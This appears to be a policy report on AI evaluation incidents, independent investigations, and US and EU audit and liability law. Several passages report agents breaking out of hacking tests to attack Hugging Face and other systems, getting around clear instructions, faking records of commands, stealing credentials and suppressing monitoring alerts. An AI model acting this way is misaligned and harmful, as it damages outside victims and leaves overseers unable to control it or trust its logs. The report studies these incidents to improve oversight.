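Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer never agreed to take part in a test. Outsiders like them bear some of the risk while the developer learns about its model, so evaluators owe them more care than they would owe a paying client who accepted the terms.

The first duty is to contain the test. Evaluators need to give the agent clear instructions, set technical limits on where it can connect, and use a monitor that can stop it during the run. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented its incidents. They may well have helped, but OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the intended method and went to great lengths to get around them.

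Tests without internet access do lose realism, as Irregular argues. But UK AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the loss must be tolerable.

If containment fails, the evaluator should tell the victims at once and give them what they need to check for damage. OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. UK AISI told GitHub before publishing and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. Anthropic contacted the company whose credentials Claude had stolen through the malicious package, but did not say in its July account who owned the other 14 systems that ran the package, or whether anyone told the owners.

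| Case | Who discovered it | Who investigated | Evidence | Time to disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI later identified its own agents | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood on the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries for METR and Redwood | Hugging Face: three days after the attack. OpenAI: eight days after it, one day after making the link | OpenAI disabled the test and locked away the main model |
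| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Irregular; METR later | 141,006 runs in the first review | Six days after discovery, about three months after the earliest | Anthropic halted its hacking tests |
| Anthropic's January incident | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic; METR later | About 481 million transcripts scanned for all four incidents | About eight months after the attack | Anthropic included it in METR's investigation |
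| Other Irregular customers | Unclear | Irregular and the customers | Irregular's logs | Unclear | Irregular disabled the scenario and promised more checks |
| UK AISI's test, July | UK AISI's security team | UK AISI; it planned a METR review | 122 runs | About eight days after discovery | UK AISI is adding network controls and live monitoring |

### What an independent investigation needs

An investigator needs logs that the agents cannot alter. OpenAI's transcripts did not record the time of each action, so METR and Redwood had to reconstruct it. Most transcripts were missing small parts. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had faked the record of at least one command, though all the fakes the team found were small, obvious trials. Developers should therefore copy logs to a separate system as the test runs. They also need to keep the logs for a long time, because Anthropic found its January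 incident in August and could not have done so without the transcripts.

The investigator should also be able to run the model again. A developer can withdraw a dangerous model from ordinary research and still keep a sealed copy for the investigation.

Staff can explain decisions when the reasons aren't recorded in the logs. The OpenAI researchers who met with METR and Redwood were forthcoming, but they were working on the investigation, and the company's earlier handling of warnings was out of scope. The outside team therefore had no mandate to establish why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. An investigator should have the right to question those staff in private.

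Anthropic has offered METR better terms. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Counted from the announcement, that period would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. Its 5 November report covered how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the investigation into the hacking incidents.

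An investigation's mandate is harder to get right than its access. METR has proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators, ideally independent researchers, would mainly examine what drove the misbehaviour and how it arose from training and deployment. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question of how it arose from training.

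One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. A public board could choose its own questions, but it might be slower. METR and Redwood agreed terms eight days after OpenAI's announcement and published four weeks later. They had help from staff who might have said less if the law had compelled them to answer.

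Developers could keep most of that speed by agreeing terms for an investigation before an incident happens. The terms would define which incidents trigger an investigation and let the investigator set the questions, while the developer could redact genuine secrets from the published report. But an investigation would still depend on the developer admitting that an incident had happened. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, incidents the company had chosen not to disclose. Victims therefore need a way to request an investigation themselves. With one, Hugging Face could have requested an investigation on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

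## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong result?

As of early December 2026, no American law requires outside testing of a frontier model before its release. Starting in 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to test a model itself and restrict its sale in the European Union. If a model passes its checks and then harms somebody, the victim's best claim is usually against the developer, because evaluators and government testers are much harder to sue.

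### Binding rules and promises

The table includes California's SB 53 of 2025, the basis for much of what followed. "Operations" are the individual calculations a developer uses to train a model, and their number is a rough measure of its size.

| Measure | Who is covered | What must be checked | Who may check it | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework and the Act's disclosure rules | An independent auditor hired by the developer | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
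| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No outside check; developers disclose safety practices and report incidents | Nobody in particular | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | Mainly developers above the same two thresholds as in Illinois | No outside check; similar disclosures | Nobody in particular | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
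| California SB 813 | Those that volunteer | Safety of AI systems and models | Independent verification organisations | From 1 January 2027 | None for staying out |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The model's risks, including by adversarial testing | The developer; the Commission can also test | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
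| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls and safety practices | External auditors hired by the companies | Auditors hired by the end of 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Mainly the largest developers | Plans for severe risks, incident reports | Independent verification organisations | Not in force | Unclear |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual sales would risk at most $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois, but up to $1.5 billion in Europe. State penalties can add up if a court finds many violations, but a developer would probably fear the publicity more.

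Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard created by California, New York and Illinois, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The three laws have similar disclosure requirements. Only Illinois requires an audit, but the audit will probably have a national effect too, because a developer has one safety framework for the whole country and the audit report will be public.

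### What an Illinois auditor will do

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

The audit mainly covers the company's conduct. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".

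If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, promises in its framework two weeks of attempts to break the model's safeguards, the auditor checks that those two weeks took place. She can't fail the developer just because she thinks two weeks is too short. But the same section of the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she also has grounds to compare the developer's public claims about Heron with its internal records. She must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

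The developer must give her access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can make her read the material on its premises and restrict her note-taking, which would slow her down.

The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe each redaction and justify it as far as it can without disclosing what it redacted. State officials, too, are entitled only to a redacted copy, so they may be unable to tell whether a redaction was proper. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers the model and for five years after that, which would help in a later lawsuit.

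The audit rules do not let the auditor or the state stop a launch, and a developer could release several models between audits. At each launch, the developer must publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, but it would apparently be lawful to report that none were.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The Act forbids payment that depends on the result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture has no reported stake in Anthropic, but the two have a joint business group, and a court might have to decide whether that disqualifies Accenture.

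### The Hugging Face test

The Act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. An attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not count. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The attack could still count if a model used deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked some records during a test of hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue either way on whether the attack meets that definition.

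Members of the public will also be able to report incidents, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the state before the developer has connected an attack to its own model. But officials don't have to review reports from the public, as they do those from developers, and the reporting rules don't give victims a right to an investigation.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). California's attorney general can enforce the law, but no independent auditor was responsible for checking whether OpenAI had complied. In Illinois, independent auditors will check developers' compliance from 2028.

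Neither New York's RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

California's newer law, SB 813, provides for independent AI auditors but does not require anyone to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes a voluntary framework in which a state agency sets requirements for independent verification organisations, which then assess AI systems and models. A developer might pay for an assessment to satisfy a large customer or an insurer, but one whose model would do badly can choose not to be assessed.

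An earlier version of the California bill, analysed by an Assembly committee, was more elaborate. It included a new state commission, a register of AI auditors, and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for models that go well beyond it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* lists the bill's source as Fathom, a policy nonprofit that wants government oversight of evaluators. A related bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 form have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct.

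### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act puts the first duty to test on the developer. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents.

The Commission has been able to check this work since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model to determine whether it complies, if the developer's documents aren't enough to establish this, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses to provide access or take the required measures.

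No other public body described so far has all of these powers. CAISI and UK AISI have expertise but need the developer's consent, and the US Commerce Department removed Fable 5 from the market under a law written for exports. But the Commission's power to restrict applies to models on the European market, so it is better suited to withdrawing a dangerous model than to stopping one before launch.

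There appears to be no public case of the Commission restricting a model under these powers. The Commission could evaluate a model without announcing it, so it is harder to know whether any evaluation has started. The powers may also have effects that the public doesn't see, if developers improve a model to avoid a formal order.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can show that it meets its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

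Signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is generous because there are so few evaluators. A developer that offered unattractive terms could truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted, so the Commission should ask to see both the terms and the list of people approached.

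### The accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers the same subjects but has no legal force. In it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, external auditors and a board committee to oversee them. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue a signatory for breaking it, for example by not hiring an auditor.

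A company might still face a deception claim if it tells customers that an outsider audits its safety work when none does. Consumer-protection law forbids deception even if the original promise was voluntary, so signing the accord carries some legal risk. Precise promises carry more risk than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers across the country to submit to review by independent verification organisations, publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on 23 July, and the Democrat Lori Trahan is among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

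The dispute is over what happens to state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said the plan would "federalise" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The discussion draft behind the bill would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. If Congress had passed that draft, it could have displaced the Illinois audit before the first one began. A developer working in fifty states can fairly complain about inconsistent rules, but a weak federal audit would be a poor replacement for a stronger state one.

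Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill by 1 December and might go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new version would override only less strict state laws and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

The bill had not passed either chamber, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that handles it, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026).

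Illinois officials can let a developer comply with the state's Act by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits at least as strict as the state's. The accord would not qualify because it isn't a law, a regulation or official guidance.

### When a model passes and then causes harm

Suppose Heron's developer passes its Illinois audit in 2028, and a month later Heron deletes the patient records of a clinic that never bought it. The Illinois Act creates no private right of action, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the clinic can't sue under it and has to rely on general law.

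The clinic would most obviously sue the developer. It could claim negligence, meaning the developer failed to take reasonable care, or strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes however careful it was. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026 on both grounds, and also for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. These are allegations, and American courts have not settled whether a model counts as a product.

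A revised EU directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by software would not need to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive protects individuals, so it would do little for a clinic that lost business records.

The audit would help Heron's developer in court, but probably not enough to end the case. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof, because the rule may set only a minimum standard. The clinic's lawyers would point out that the auditor checked whether the developer followed its framework but never tested whether Heron deletes records. A bad audit would hurt the developer more than a good one would help, since a victim's lawyers could build their case on a report that lists "material deviations".

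Some legislators have wanted to give developers more protection. The first version of SB 813 might have protected developers of certified models in civil suits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The bill changed so much before it passed that the first version doesn't show what the final law does. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would consider a developer to have met one of its duties if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

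A scheme like SB 813 relies on developers volunteering for checks, and a legal shield gives them a strong reason to do so. But the shield moves the cost of a mistake to the victim. Even 300 clean test runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in 100, so an honest auditor could certify Heron and the clinic could still lose its records. A smaller reward would be safer, such as protection only from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The developer would still have to pay for the harm.

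### Can the victim sue the evaluator?

The audit section of the Illinois Act neither shields auditors from lawsuits nor gives victims a claim against them. Courts would probably begin with the law on accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on carelessly certified accounts could not recover from the auditor for negligence, because a mistake might otherwise make an accountant liable for unlimited sums to people she had never dealt with. The court left open a claim for fraud. Later courts have relaxed the rule in many states, but mostly for people the auditor knew would rely on her work. That would probably not help the clinic, which had never heard of Heron's auditor.

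A European case about breast implants is a closer match. The French manufacturer PIP filled implants with industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits, but had to act if it saw evidence that something was wrong. National law would decide whether it owed the patients damages. An AI auditor who checks a company's procedures is in much the same position. She may not be liable for failing to test Heron, but she could be if she reads a log of deleted records and does nothing.

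Full liability would drive many evaluators away. METR, for example, takes no payment for its evaluations, and an incident causing $1 billion in damage would exceed the $71 million in commitments it announced in August by a factor of about 14. With no liability, careless auditors would risk only their reputations, and developers may prefer lenient auditors. It seems reasonable to hold paid auditors liable for dishonesty and gross carelessness, up to a limit they can insure, and to hold evaluators who take no payment liable only for dishonesty.

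Developers can also take legal action against evaluators, but signatories to the EU code promise not to sue independent evaluators who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

### Can the victim sue the government?

If CAISI had tested Heron and missed the fault, the clinic would have little chance of winning a lawsuit against the United States. Federal law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this exception to aviation officials who had relied on spot checks to certify an aircraft. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because the family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data the rules required.

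CAISI appears to have no binding list of tests to run before a launch, so its position resembles the aviation officials' more than the vaccine regulators'. Oddly, government testers are safer from lawsuits when the law describes their tests less precisely. A statute that fixed minimum tests would make CAISI easier to hold to account, but it might also make its officials more reluctant to give an opinion.

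British testers would probably also be hard to sue for missing a fault, since English courts seldom make public bodies pay for failing to protect people from someone else's product. A government could not so easily blame another party's product for harm caused by its own test, for example if UK AISI's agents had damaged a stranger's system in July.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. Neither claim requires a death or $1 billion in damage.

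The first claim rests partly on Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been too minor to publish. A court would need to see what OpenAI had promised to disclose before it could call the gap deceptive.

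For the second claim, California argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its value to society, as IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI could reply that somebody has to find out how well models can hack. California's case is strongest if the state shows that OpenAI could have learned the same thing in a properly closed test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given OpenAI's choice of a flawed testing environment.

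California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. The state's other requests matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a court order changing how the company tests models. Under such an order, a judge could supervise OpenAI's testing more closely than any American regulator does.

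OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He listed OpenAI's detailed technical and independent reports among the steps it had taken since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI is thus using the work of METR and Redwood Research in its public defence. But it had excluded the adequacy of its safeguards and its response from their investigation, so a judge should give their report little weight on those two subjects.

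Bonta also cites OpenAI's own publications against it. The company disclosed that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed monitoring alerts, and it found in a research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But in the complaint Bonta also cites the undisclosed incidents as evidence of deception, so silence would be risky too. The law could reduce this problem by making prompt disclosure a reason for a lower penalty.

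No court has ruled on any of this. A few days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, demanding that they suspend AI development. That is a much larger request than California's, and a court is less likely to grant it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is at an earlier stage. One of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, which does not mean it has accused them of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but for a first offence it usually has to seek an order, and can fine the company only for breaking it. Because the inquiry covers the whole industry, it could address OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

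### Staff who report a danger

Employees often know about a failure before auditors do. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will forbid retaliation against people who report violations of its Act in good faith, and will require developers to have internal channels for staff whose work involves critical safety incidents.

California's SB 53 protects safety staff when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but the list does not include outside evaluators. A safety researcher who tells an evaluator such as METR about a broken monitor may therefore have less protection than one who reports the same fault to the state, although METR would probably understand it faster. The three researchers OpenAI fired around the beginning of October would face this problem if their case depended on contact with evaluators. OpenAI says they mishandled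 sensitive information, which a whistleblower law may not excuse in any case.

Legislators could add the company's official auditor to the list of protected recipients. This would not put the developer's secrets at greater risk, because the auditor would already have a duty of confidentiality.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The best reason for a legal duty is that companies can withdraw their promises. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators gave them less than Altman had offered in September. A law also keeps careful companies from being at a disadvantage, because their competitors have to pay for the same audit. Opposition is weaker than one might expect. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing.

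The field could probably supply enough auditors for the Illinois law by 2028, though critics object that there are too few. If the law covered eight developers and each audit took as much work as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, about 24 person-months, the audits would occupy 16 people full-time for a year. But the field may struggle to find 16 who are skilled enough, have no ties to the developer they audit, and aren't already testing its models under another agreement.

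Box-ticking is the more serious danger, because the developer writes the framework that the auditor will use to judge it, and a vague framework is the easiest to pass. The Illinois Act requires the developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, which may embarrass a company that weakens its rules, but the Act does little about a framework that was weak from the start. A state agency could fix this by setting a few minimum tests for every framework and revising them each year.

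Compulsory audits may also favour large firms. An audit that costs $5 million would take 1% of the revenue of a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold, and 0.01% of the revenue of one with $50 billion. The threshold exempts start-ups, but it would also exempt a company with $490 million in revenue and a very dangerous model. It would be better to base the requirement on capability instead of revenue, and to use public money to help small developers pay. But somebody would first have to measure the capability of every developer's models, and Illinois has no testing centre of its own to do it.
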